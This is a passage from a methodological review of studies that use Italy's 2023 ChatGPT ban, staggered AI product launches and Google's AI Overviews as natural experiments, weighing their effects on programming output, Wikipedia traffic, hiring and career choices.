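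Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. Their data cover 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. They matched Italian users with similar French and Portuguese ones, then counted new projects, saved changes to code and changes proposed to a project's owners. During the ban the Italian total fell by 6.4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%, and it recovered when ChatGPT came back. Novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, produced 15.2% less, while the most experienced quarter showed no change. The number of programming languages used for the first time fell by 8.4%, but this drop is significant only at the 10% level.

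| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, revision | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Outcome | Any release that day | Any productive action that day | Number of productive actions that week |
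| Overall result | −50%, only for users with an organisation | No clear change | −6.4% |
| Less experienced users | No clear change | About +8% | −15.2% |

### Why do the results differ?

The two versions of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper conflict less than their headline results suggest. Broad measures of activity show no clear overall change in either version. The 50% figure comes from one rare kind of event, which the revision no longer treats separately.

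Bonabi and colleagues think the revision missed the fall in output because its window was too short, since software development runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. Their own weekly estimates make this unlikely. Their weeks run from Saturday to Friday, so the first week of the ban, 1 to 7 April, includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Output fell most in that week, by 7.9% compared with the last week before the ban. The fall was 2.9% in the second week, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. A study that stopped in the first week should therefore have found a larger fall than a longer study would, but the revision found none.

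The choice of outcome is a more plausible explanation. A programmer who goes from 20 saved changes a day to 10 has halved their output by Bonabi and colleagues' measure, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure doesn't change, because it records only whether the person did anything that day. Totals also depend heavily on the most active users, whereas the yes-or-no measure weights everyone equally. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they use counts, so the choice of outcome is probably not the whole explanation.

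The choice of comparison countries may affect the results because the ban began a week before Easter. Kreitmeir and Raschky end their comparison on the Thursday before Easter because they treat Good Friday as a public holiday in all four of their countries, but it is an ordinary working day in Italy and most of France, and in most of Spain the holiday begins on the Thursday. If Spanish programmers stopped work early, Italians would look more productive by comparison. However, the results held when Kreitmeir and Raschky left out each comparison country in turn, and they found no similar pattern in the same week of 2022.

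Holidays are a bigger worry for the longer study. The two weeks with the largest falls were the one before Easter and the one containing 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. In 2023 it fell on a Tuesday, so Italians could get a four-day weekend by taking the Monday off. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of official working days, but this can't account for the extra leave people take around a holiday.

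Their result also depends on which weeks before the ban serve as the baseline. Italian output relative to France and Portugal was about 6% higher in early February than just before the ban. The weekly estimates show an average fall of 6.4% compared with all eight weeks before the ban, but only about 4% compared with the last four.

The opposite results for beginners are harder to explain. The teams' different definitions of a beginner can't plausibly account for them. One team counts the newer half of accounts and found that they produced 8% more, while the other counts the newest quarter and found that they produced 15% less. For both to be true, the rest of the newer half would have had to produce about 31% more, but Bonabi and colleagues found no such gain among users with intermediate experience. Applying each team's outcome measure to the other team's sample would show which of their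 choices matter.

### The ban reached other professions

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used methods for detecting AI-written text and found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI while ChatGPT was unavailable. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than analysts abroad who covered the same companies. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use, as we would expect if the ban was the cause.

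This comparison controls for anything that happened to the companies themselves, but not for Italian holidays. It also provides evidence that AI use fell, which the GitHub studies lack because they can't observe who was using ChatGPT.

### How much access did the ban remove?

Users in Italy could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported a vendor's estimate that VPN use in Italy had risen by 400%. According to Silicon Scotland's *VPN downloads in Italy skyrocket by 400% after ChatGPT block*, Italians installed one of the ten leading VPN apps about 4,200 times on an average day in March, 9,300 times on 31 March and about 21,000 times on 1 April.

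Over the first four days, this adds up to nearly 50,000 more installations than usual. If only one Italian adult in a hundred had been using ChatGPT, the extra installations would equal about a tenth of those users. But counting installations of leading apps misses people who already had a VPN or used a free one in their browser. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, found that searches for free VPNs and for a browser with a built-in VPN were among the fastest-rising queries connected with ChatGPT. The share of users who got around the ban is unknown.

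Getting around a ban is non-compliance, which usually makes the effect of the ban look smaller than the effect of losing the tool, so Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their revised estimates as a lower bound. But getting around a ban also takes time, and in the first version of their paper they thought this was the likely reason for the fall in releases. If so, the fall measured the inconvenience of the ban rather than the usefulness of ChatGPT, which violates the exclusion condition.

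Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by repeating their analysis for only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people would have turned to VPNs by then. Their results hardly changed. But the installation figures contradict that assumption, since the surge peaked on 1 April, the first day of that week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky, and Bertomeu and colleagues, point out that many companies prohibit VPNs, which could bypass the ban, on work devices. The ban was probably more effective at cutting off office workers than pupils and students with their own laptops, who are the people most likely to be choosing a degree.

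Programmers could also switch to other AI tools. Copilot, GitHub's code-completion assistant, stayed available throughout the ban. To check whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. We would expect a smaller fall in the supported languages if some people had switched, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

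The studies disagree about whether rival chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky's revision lists Claude and Google's Bard as accessible alternatives, whereas Bonabi and colleagues say that no general-purpose rival was available in any of their three countries. Bertomeu and colleagues support the second account on Bard, which they say launched in Europe on 13 July 2023. But people didn't need an official launch to use these models. On 3 April, Antonio (2023), a member of an Italian mailing list, suggested replacing a VPN with Poe, a website that gave access to several models, including Claude, GPT-4 and ChatGPT itself. Someone in Italy who wanted career advice from an AI could still get it, possibly from the same model as before.

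### One treated country

Only one country lost ChatGPT, however many users these studies include. Both GitHub teams cluster their standard errors by user, which allows for a person's activity being related from one day to the next. This is sensible, but it still treats different Italians as independent of one another, which they are not if something else affects the whole country, such as a long weekend, a strike or a spell of good weather.

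The true standard error of such a comparison is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{C}\right)}$$

where s is the error due to differences between individual users, σ is how much a country's output typically shifts between the two periods for reasons of its own, and C is the number of comparison countries, if all count equally. Adding users reduces only s, and s is all that clustering by user estimates.

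In Bonabi and colleagues' study, s is about 2.2% and C is 2. If σ is 1%, the true standard error is about 2.6%, and the 6.4% fall in output is still statistically significant. If σ is 3%, the standard error rises to about 4.3%, and the fall is no longer significant. The result changes at a σ of about 2%, and three countries are too few to show whether σ is above or below that. Italy's weekly output relative to the other two countries varied within a range of 8 points in the eight weeks before the ban, but some of this variation comes from individual users.

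Another result from Bonabi and colleagues suggests that national shifts unrelated to ChatGPT can be large. Their measure of knowledge sharing, which counts code reviews, reported issues and discussions, did not change clearly during the ban. In the four weeks afterwards, it was 9.6% higher than before the ban, a difference that is significant at the 5% level when they cluster by user. They suggest that renewed access freed up time for helping others, but Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so this doesn't explain why they shared more afterwards than they had before it. Something unrelated to ChatGPT may have raised Italy's figures by almost a tenth.

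Clustering by country doesn't solve the problem either. The method attributes Italy's entire average change to the ban, which leaves no variation for estimating how much Italy fluctuates on its own.

A more reliable test is to treat each country in turn as if it had the ban, and check whether the estimate for Italy is the most extreme. With four countries, Italy would come first by chance one time in four, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. With three, it can't be lower than 0.33. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper used data from 25 EU countries for VPN searches and the use of Tor, another tool for evading blocks, which allows a p-value as low as 0.04. The data can therefore provide much stronger evidence that Italians tried to get around the ban than that their programming output changed.

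### Could the ban show an effect on occupational sorting?

The outcome in these studies closest to occupational sorting is the use of new programming languages, because the languages programmers know affect which jobs they can do. Bonabi and colleagues found that among users with intermediate experience, first use of languages for operating systems and similar software fell by about half during the ban. First use of general-purpose languages, such as Python and Java, showed no clear change. But these users were already programmers, the estimates rest on small numbers, and the study divides users by experience, not gender.

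University admissions would be a more direct outcome to study, but the ban came at the wrong time of year for that. Italian pupils take their final school exams in June, and most new students enrol between July and the autumn, so those who started a degree in 2023 had months to consult ChatGPT after it came back. The main exception is medicine, whose national entrance test had a session in mid-April. But candidates had to register in advance, and there was a second session in July.

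In the ten months from ChatGPT's release to the end of September 2023, Italy was without it for four weeks. If prospective students asked for advice at a steady rate over that period, the ban could have affected only about a tenth of their questions.

Generative AI also had fewer users in 2023 than it does now. Gambacorta, Jappelli and Oliviero (2025), in *Exploring household adoption and usage of generative AI*, report that in April 2024, a year after the ban, 36.7% of Italians aged 18 to 75 had used generative AI in the previous 12 months, and 20.1% used it monthly. Students used it more than others. The share of Italians using ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch, was almost certainly lower.

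School pupils under 18 who gave their age honestly may not have regained access to ChatGPT when the ban ended, because the regulator required OpenAI to ask all users in Italy for their age and keep out those who said they were minors. Researchers who compare the months before and after the ban therefore can't assume that these pupils had the same access in both periods.

Hiring data are better suited to a short event, because Italian employers must report each new hire's start date to the authorities. But someone who started a job in April will often have applied in February or March, before the ban. Many of those who applied during the ban would have started in May or June, alongside people who applied after it ended. A researcher would need the date of each application, which hiring records don't contain.

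The ban may also have changed how many people employers wanted to hire. Bertomeu and colleagues found that share prices of Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI fell by about 9% during the ban relative to those with low exposure. The gap did not close in the two months after ChatGPT returned, perhaps because investors feared more regulation. If the exposed companies also postponed hiring, the mix of occupations among new recruits would have changed even without any change in the career advice people received.

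The ban's publicity could also have influenced people who never used ChatGPT. Bolici and colleagues collected 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on X. Posts rose from 92 a day in the week before the ban to 462 a day during it, and the share that were negative rose from 34% to 61%. The regulator also ordered an information campaign in all the main Italian media by 15 May. The campaign was about personal data, but the wider debate could easily have made pupils think about what AI would do to the jobs they were considering.

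Even if a study dealt with all these problems and found that the ban raised women's share of computing applicants, this would be an access effect that need not involve stereotyped advice. Gambacorta and colleagues found that, among Italians who had heard of generative AI, men were about 7 percentage points more likely than women to have used it. A ban therefore takes a tool away from more men than women. If ChatGPT had been helping a larger share of the men considering a computing degree learn to code, losing it could put off proportionally more of them. Women's share of applicants would then rise even if ChatGPT had given no career advice.

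A study of the ban could at best look for a pattern that other effects are unlikely to produce. If ChatGPT had been giving stereotyped advice, its absence should have led more women to choose male-dominated subjects and more men to choose female-dominated ones across many fields, whereas the loss of coding help would mainly affect computing. But the pattern would appear only if the advice people got instead was less stereotyped than ChatGPT's, and none of these studies recorded whom Italians asked during the ban.

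## Can launch dates that differ between countries be used?

Launch dates have two advantages over Italy's ban. The gap between countries can last months or years instead of four weeks, and the early and late groups can each include many countries. But countries that get a service late often differ in other ways from those that get it early. The most developed study of this kind compares languages instead of countries, and it measures visits to Wikipedia, which are only distantly related to careers.

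### How often do launch dates differ?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of its 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

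Delays caused by privacy regulation are useful for research on careers because regulators don't base their decisions on which occupations people enter. But people who are waiting for a delayed model can usually use an older one or a competitor's, so the delay changes which AI they use and not whether they use any. Delays can also be too short to study. Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model of its day, reached web users in the EU 71 days after the US, and a gap of that length can easily fall between two annual deadlines for university applications. People mostly use text for career advice, and text faced fewer barriers than images, audio and video.

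New cases are becoming rare. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They restricted some models to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June. Future studies will therefore have to use past delays, or delays to products instead of models. For example, Google's AI-written search summaries were still unavailable in France throughout those five months.

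### The countries that never got ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it left out several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) uses quarterly GitHub figures to compare 120 countries that had access with 27 that did not.

These numbers of countries are almost large enough to study sorting. If the share of applicants choosing stereotypical fields moves by 0.3 points a year in each country for unrelated reasons, as in the earlier example, 120 countries against 27 could detect an effect of about 0.25 points. The assumed effect was 0.2. But the calculation only works if the 27 countries would otherwise have developed like the 120, and Quispe and Grijalba's own results suggest that they would not:

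| Outcome per 100,000 inhabitants | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899 | +595 (not significant) | +646 |
| Projects | 1,098 | +1,657 | +465 (not significant) | +205 (not significant) |
| Developers | 527 | +579 | +14 (not significant) | +52 (not significant) |

A synthetic control is a mix of comparison countries, weighted to resemble the affected countries before the event. Synthetic difference-in-differences also weights the comparison countries, but the mix only has to move in parallel with the affected countries, not match their level.

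According to the ordinary method, ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developers. An effect that large isn't believable, whether the data cover the two quarters after launch that the paper describes or the five that its number of observations implies. In an interview with GitHub (2024), Quispe said he preferred the synthetic version because parallel trends did not hold.

One likely reason is that the outcomes are absolute numbers. Suppose that activity grows by 20% everywhere, with or without AI. A country with 1,000 uploads per 100,000 people gains 200, and a country with 100 gains 20. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 180 uploads, although the true effect is zero.

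The preferred method may not have solved this. Its estimated effect of ChatGPT is 1.7 extra developers using the programming language Rust per 100,000 inhabitants, from a baseline of 0.4. That would be a fivefold increase, and Rust was already gaining users quickly.

The excluded countries also had their own upheavals. Russia invaded Ukraine nine months before ChatGPT's launch, and many programmers left Russia. China lifted most of its Covid restrictions a week after the launch. Both events could easily have changed which jobs people wanted or could get, and weighting past trends cannot remove the effect of a shock that happens at the same time as the treatment.

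### Did people in those countries go without?

At a conference in Munich, other researchers objected that people in the excluded countries could reach ChatGPT through VPNs. Quispe answered that the restrictions still made it much harder to adopt, but the evidence is against this, at least for scientists.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how many scientists used ChatGPT to write the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in 22.29% of preprints from China and 11.07% of those from countries with legal access. The first major Chinese chatbot, Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of that month.

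Over the whole period after ChatGPT's launch, use was higher in countries without legal access than in countries with it, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points in a sample of mostly computing, mathematics and physics. In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot, there was no clear difference in either group of fields.

Perhaps Chinese scientists needed more help with English and would have used ChatGPT even more without the restrictions. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries, though the need for help with English may also vary among the countries compared.

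These figures are estimated from word choice, and scientists who must publish in English have an unusually strong reason to get around a block. A pupil in Shanghai choosing what to study has less reason to, and we don't know how many pupils did. But if the pattern were the same for pupils, the comparison would give an effect with the wrong sign. Suppose using AI lowers an outcome by 4 points per user, and use is 8 percentage points higher in the excluded countries. The average outcome would fall by 0.32 points more there, so a researcher who assumed those countries had no AI would report that ChatGPT raised it.

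Job data exist for many countries. LinkUp's *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026) describes a Georgia State University analysis of 77.8 million job postings in 186 countries. The analysis's main finding, according to LinkUp's *Measuring the AI Hiring Shift*, is that firms changed the kinds of jobs they advertised more than the number. A study of career advice would have to separate this change in demand from any effect of the advice.

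### Google's AI Overviews and Wikipedia

AI Overviews are AI-written answers that Google places above its ordinary search results. Google made them a standard part of search in the US in mid-May 2024, so people saw them without signing up. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the launch to measure whether the summaries reduce visits to Wikipedia.

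Wikipedia publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines every month, and many subjects have an article in several languages. The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. English is the affected group because about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. German and French are the comparison groups because most of their readers live in European countries where Google had not yet launched the summaries. Because the articles are matched by subject, an event that makes people everywhere curious about a subject affects both versions.

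Their model is

$$E[R_{ilm}] = \exp(\alpha_{il} + \delta_m + \beta \cdot \text{English}_l \cdot \text{Post}_m)$$

where R is the number of visits from search engines to article i in language l in month m. The term α allows each version of each article its own usual popularity, and δ covers anything that changes both languages in the same proportion in a given month. English and Post both equal 1 for English articles from May 2024 onwards, so β measures the extra change in English traffic after the launch. The exponential makes this a comparison of percentage changes, which avoids the problem with absolute numbers in the GitHub study.

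We can reproduce the result from the average number of visits per article and month:

| | Before launch | After launch | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |
| English (matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | 0.842 |
| French | 578 | 511 | 0.885 |

Visits fell in every language, but more in English. Dividing 0.843 by 0.892 gives about 0.945, so English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German (rough 95% interval 3% to 8%). It fell by 4.82% relative to French (2% to 7%). The summaries reduced visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month.

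Two checks support this result, though both rest on only five months of data. English traffic was not steadily diverging from traffic in the other two languages before the launch, and testing a false launch date in March 2024 shows no significant effect.

The researchers also tested how much unrelated drift would undermine the result. They let the gap between the languages shift each month after the launch by some fraction of its largest monthly shift beforehand. The fall remains statistically significant up to a fraction of 40% for German and 35% for French. They call this considerable robustness, since the shifts could add up over eight months. But the fall would no longer be statistically significant if the gap could shift each month by as much as its largest monthly shift before the launch.

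Seasonal differences could also distort the comparison, because the "before" months run from December to April and the "after" months from May to December. American schools break up for the summer earlier than German ones, so English traffic might fall relative to German in early summer even without AI. A full year of earlier data would let the researchers compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

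The estimate also depends on the comparison language. Compared with 315,054 matched Japanese articles, English traffic fell by an estimated 16.53%, about three times the German and French estimates. The Japanese comparison covers only the first three months after the launch, which may explain part of the difference. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat it only as support for the direction of the effect, which seems right. The difference also suggests that the true uncertainty is greater than the German and French intervals imply.

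The direction of the effect is probably correct. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8%.

### What is lost by using language instead of country

Wikipedia's figures don't show where readers are, so language has to stand in for country. This works well for the comparison groups, since about 77% of German Wikipedia's traffic comes from Germany and 77% of French Wikipedia's from France. It works much less well for English Wikipedia, which gets 40% of its traffic from the US. If the launch affected only that traffic, an overall fall of 5.45% means US traffic fell by about 13.6%.

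Even that correction is uncertain, because the affected share grew during the study. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent the same 12,000 queries to Google from 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2024 they found AI Overviews in seven countries, including the UK and India, where many people read English Wikipedia. As more traffic became exposed, the right number to divide by rose above 0.4 by an unknown amount.

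An article's language is also a poor guide to who reads it. A German student who reads about engineering in English counts as in the affected group, although Google was not yet showing summaries in Germany. The figures also don't separate readers by gender or age. University admissions statistics usually record both country and gender, so a study of sorting would not need to use language as a substitute for country. But it would not have the half a million matched pairs that make the Wikipedia estimates precise.

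### When countries launch one after another

Researchers with several launch dates often put all the countries into one regression and estimate a single effect. That estimate can be badly wrong if the effect changes over time.

Suppose country A gets an AI service in period 1 and country B gets it in period 2. In each country, the service raises some outcome by 1 point at first and by 3 points one period later, and nothing else changes.

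| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between periods 0 and 1, A gains 1 point and B gains nothing, so difference-in-differences gives the correct answer of +1. Between periods 1 and 2, B gains 1 point because it has just got the service, but A gains 2, from 1 to 3, because the effect there is still growing. Comparing B with A therefore gives 1 − 2 = −1, as if the service had lowered the outcome in B.

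The standard regression, which adjusts for fixed differences between countries and between periods, averages these two comparisons. Its estimate is exactly 0, even though every true effect is positive.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each country only with countries that don't have the service yet. If a third country, C, stays at 0 throughout, comparing A with C gives +1 in period 1 and +3 in period 2, and comparing B with C gives +1 in period 2. All three estimates are correct. A researcher can report the effect separately for each period since launch, or average the three estimates to get about 1.7.

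But without country C, we could recover only the +1 for period 1, because no country is left for comparison once B has the service. The remedy removes the bias by dropping comparisons, and it stops working when the last country launches. It also still assumes parallel trends, which is harder to believe if the countries that wait longest are the most unusual.

The effects of AI could plausibly grow after launch. Aral and colleagues found that 42% of their queries from the US returned an AI answer in 2024 and 67% in 2025. The queries were identical in both years, so the increase came from Google and not from changes in what people searched for. Using the US as a comparison for a country where the launch came in 2025 would repeat the mistake of comparing B with A.

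Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan avoid the problem by ending their data before Google introduced the summaries in the comparison countries. Their German and French series stop in December 2024, and their Japanese series stops in July 2024, the month before the launch in Japan.

Early launches can also spoil the "before" period. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares ordinary and adult forums on the discussion site Reddit to test whether Google's AI Overviews increased activity there. It uses 15 August 2024 as the main launch date, when Google expanded the summaries abroad. Reddit's American users had already had them for three months, so the baseline may include part of the effect. The estimated rise in comments is 12.0% with the August date and 10.1% with the American launch date in May, so the conclusion holds with either.

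### Could researchers study searches about careers in Europe?

Europe offers the best remaining opportunity. According to PPC Land, Google launched AI Overviews in Germany, Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Austria, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland on 26 March 2025. The launch in France followed on 22 July 2026, a date Lellouche (2026) confirms in *Google AI Overviews*. For almost sixteen months, France, a large country, did not have AI Overviews while several of its neighbours did.

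The reason for the delay is probably unrelated to careers. Google has not explained it, but PPC Land points to France's strict rules on paying publishers for their content and to the €250 million fine the French competition authority imposed on Google in 2024. Fewer people should also get around the restriction than with ChatGPT, because Google decides whether to show the summaries based on a person's physical location, not their account settings, and few people would use a VPN just to see a summary.

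A study could repeat the Wikipedia design with articles about occupations and degree subjects, but a summary can reduce visits to an article without changing anyone's interest in its subject. Suppose Google shows summaries for more searches about nursing than about engineering, and visits fall by 6% for the nursing article and 4% for the engineering article. This could look like a shift in interest from nursing to engineering, when people may have just read about nursing on Google's page. Records from Google's Search Console, which shows website owners how people reach their pages, have the same problem. Gabe (2026) used these records in *Google AI Overviews Roll Out in France* to study clicks after the French launch.

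Degree applications would be a better outcome to measure, because a summary can't replace an application. A researcher could compare women's share of applicants to each subject in the nine countries with their share in France, before and after March 2025. France would be a proper comparison until July 2026, so the study could cover two annual rounds of applications. But it would be the only comparison country, and with ten countries, the test that treats each one in turn as the exception can't produce a p-value below 0.1.

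Another complication is AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. PPC Land reports that it launched in more than 40 additional countries and territories, including in Europe, on 7 October 2025, but not in France. Until then, the difference between France and its neighbours was mostly the summaries, but from October it also included AI Mode.

The French launch of July 2026 is a worse event to study, although its timing looks convenient. French pupils submit their university choices early in the year, and the first to have had the summaries throughout will do so in 2027. But the nine neighbours already had the summaries, so using them as a comparison would repeat the error in the example of countries A and B. AI Mode also arrived in France on the same day, and two days earlier Google had published instructions for a setting that lets websites keep their content out of both features.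 Clubic's *Google va faire entrer son moteur de recherche dans l'ère d'AI Overviews* (2026) had already reported on 30 June that the launch would happen before 23 September. The advance notice probably made little difference to pupils, who couldn't use the summaries any sooner, but it gave careers websites time to prepare.

An effect of AI Overviews would be closer to a content effect than one of ChatGPT, because summaries don't write essays or computer programs and their influence on career choices is less likely to be confused with help on homework. They may also be common in searches about work. In the seven countries that had them in 2024, the share of business, finance and employment queries with an AI answer rose by 69% within a year. However, a search for "what does an engineer do" doesn't normally reveal the person's gender, so Google can't steer women and men in different directions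 as a chatbot did in *Contaminated Collaboration*. AI Overviews could affect sorting only if women and men react differently to the same description.

### A tool with a known model

When a website offers its own AI tool in some countries first, its content is much easier to study. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case at Change.org, where anyone can start a petition. All users in the US, Britain and Canada had the site's tool for drafting petitions for eleven weeks, from October to December 2023, before users in Australia got it. The tool used the same model and instructions throughout those weeks, so the researchers didn't have to guess which AI people had been using.

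The tool changed the texts a great deal. The median petition grew by 54 words, or 49%, and the average similarity between petitions rose by 23%. The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in countries with access, so non-compliance was modest. But readers did not respond better. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +1.3.

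The same design would suit a job site that introduces a tool for writing advertisements. Researchers could first measure whether the tool made advertisements for nurses or engineers more stereotyped, and then whether the share of women among applicants changed. The petition study shows that the first effect can be large while the second is too small to detect. Researchers would also need to know the applicants' gender and check whether the tool changed which jobs employers advertised.

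## Can ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 serve as the dividing line?

OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world at once, so within a country there is usually no group that got it later. Researchers who treat the launch as a natural experiment instead test whether occupations with high AI exposure scores changed more after November 2022 than those with low scores. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind since then, but those occupations were already in trouble before the launch, and several other shocks hit them at about the same time. Even a perfect version of this design would measure AI's effect on the demand for work and on people's beliefs about it, not the effect of AI's advice.

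### Comparing occupations instead of people

The exposure score in many of these studies comes from Eloundou and others (2024), who rated the tasks in an American database of occupations. As Frank and colleagues explain, a task gets 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, so dishwashers score 0 and mathematicians 1. A typical regression is

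$$\log Y_{jt} = \alpha_j + \delta_t + \beta \cdot \text{Exposure}_j \cdot \text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

where Y is, for example, the number of people working in occupation j in month t, and ε is random error. The other terms work as in the Wikipedia model, with occupations in place of articles. If β is −0.3, an occupation with a score of 0.7 has shrunk by about 16% relative to one with a score of 0.1.

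The design can only show relative changes between occupations, because any effect of AI that was equal in all of them would be included in δ, the change they have in common. The parallel trends assumption here is that, without ChatGPT, the employment of software developers and roofers would have changed by the same percentage after 2022. That is hard to believe of the years after a pandemic in which developers moved to working from home and roofers did not.

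### Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind

The best-known evidence for an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

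Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so the gap is harder to attribute to a shock that hits a whole occupation. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. It is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automated use of the chatbot Claude had about 10% lower employment growth among the youngest workers, 4% lower among those aged 26 to 30, and no significant difference among those over 40. Where people mostly use Claude to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising.

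Using government records, Tucker (2026) also found in *You're (not) Hired* that in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's launch. Their employment there was down 12% after ten quarters. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that, after statistical adjustment, some of these trends may predate the launch.

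Demand for freelance work should change faster than ordinary employment, because clients can switch to AI for their next job. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted postings on a large freelancing platform into 116 skill groups. Demand for skills that ChatGPT can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50% relative to its projected trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Over the same period, demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%. A general slump in online work would not easily explain both changes. But these postings are for short tasks, so we can learn little from them about the occupations people train for.

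### The decline started before the launch

Frank and colleagues call the launch a faulty natural experiment. They calculated unemployment risk for 22 groups of occupations from 2015 to October 2025. This risk is roughly the chance that someone in a given occupation is claiming unemployment insurance. In the exposed groups, it reached a low in early 2022, rose in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and then levelled off.

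The choice of the "before" period therefore matters a great deal:

| Average unemployment risk | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.84% | 2.45% | 4.57% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.32% | 2.62% | 3.21% |
| Construction | 11.75% | 8.36% | 8.80% |

The risk rose by 87% in computing and 5% in construction compared with 2022. Compared with 2015–19, it rose by 19% in computing and fell by 25% in construction. Computing did worse than construction on either baseline, so the early start doesn't rule out a later change.

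Frank and colleagues also had an algorithm search for dates when the level of risk changed. It found a break in April 2022 and none at the launch, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The April 2022 break appears in all five exposure groups, so it isn't specific to exposed occupations. The algorithm also required at least 12 months between breaks, so after April 2022 it could not place another until April 2023, which is where it found the next one in the two most exposed groups. The risk flattened or fell after that later break, which does count against an AI effect.

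Unemployment claims also miss people who never got a first job, the group that most concerns Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to study them. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier cohorts to start in the most exposed tenth of jobs, but this shortfall began before the launch and changed little when it happened. These graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests the market had worsened for graduates generally.

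The estimated change in unemployment risk after ChatGPT's launch depends on how Frank and colleagues account for interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022. When their regression lets interest rates affect occupations exposed to AI differently from others, the post-launch term is negative and not statistically significant. Without that adjustment, the ratio of unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation to that in an unexposed one is 82% higher after the launch.

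This doesn't prove that interest rates were to blame. The rate exceeded 3% in only two months before the launch, so it is hard to separate the effect of high interest rates from that of ChatGPT's launch. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it the main reason not to use the launch date. Rates were also near zero in 2020 and 2021, when exposed workers kept their jobs more easily because they could work from home. The regression has no separate term for the pandemic, so its estimate for interest rates may include some of the pandemic's effect.

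### Other shocks that could look like AI

Interest rates are one of several simultaneous shocks, and each could have produced a gap between exposed and unexposed occupations without any help from AI:

| Shock | Timing | How it could look like an AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022 | Costlier borrowing makes companies that invest for future growth, such as software firms, hire less |
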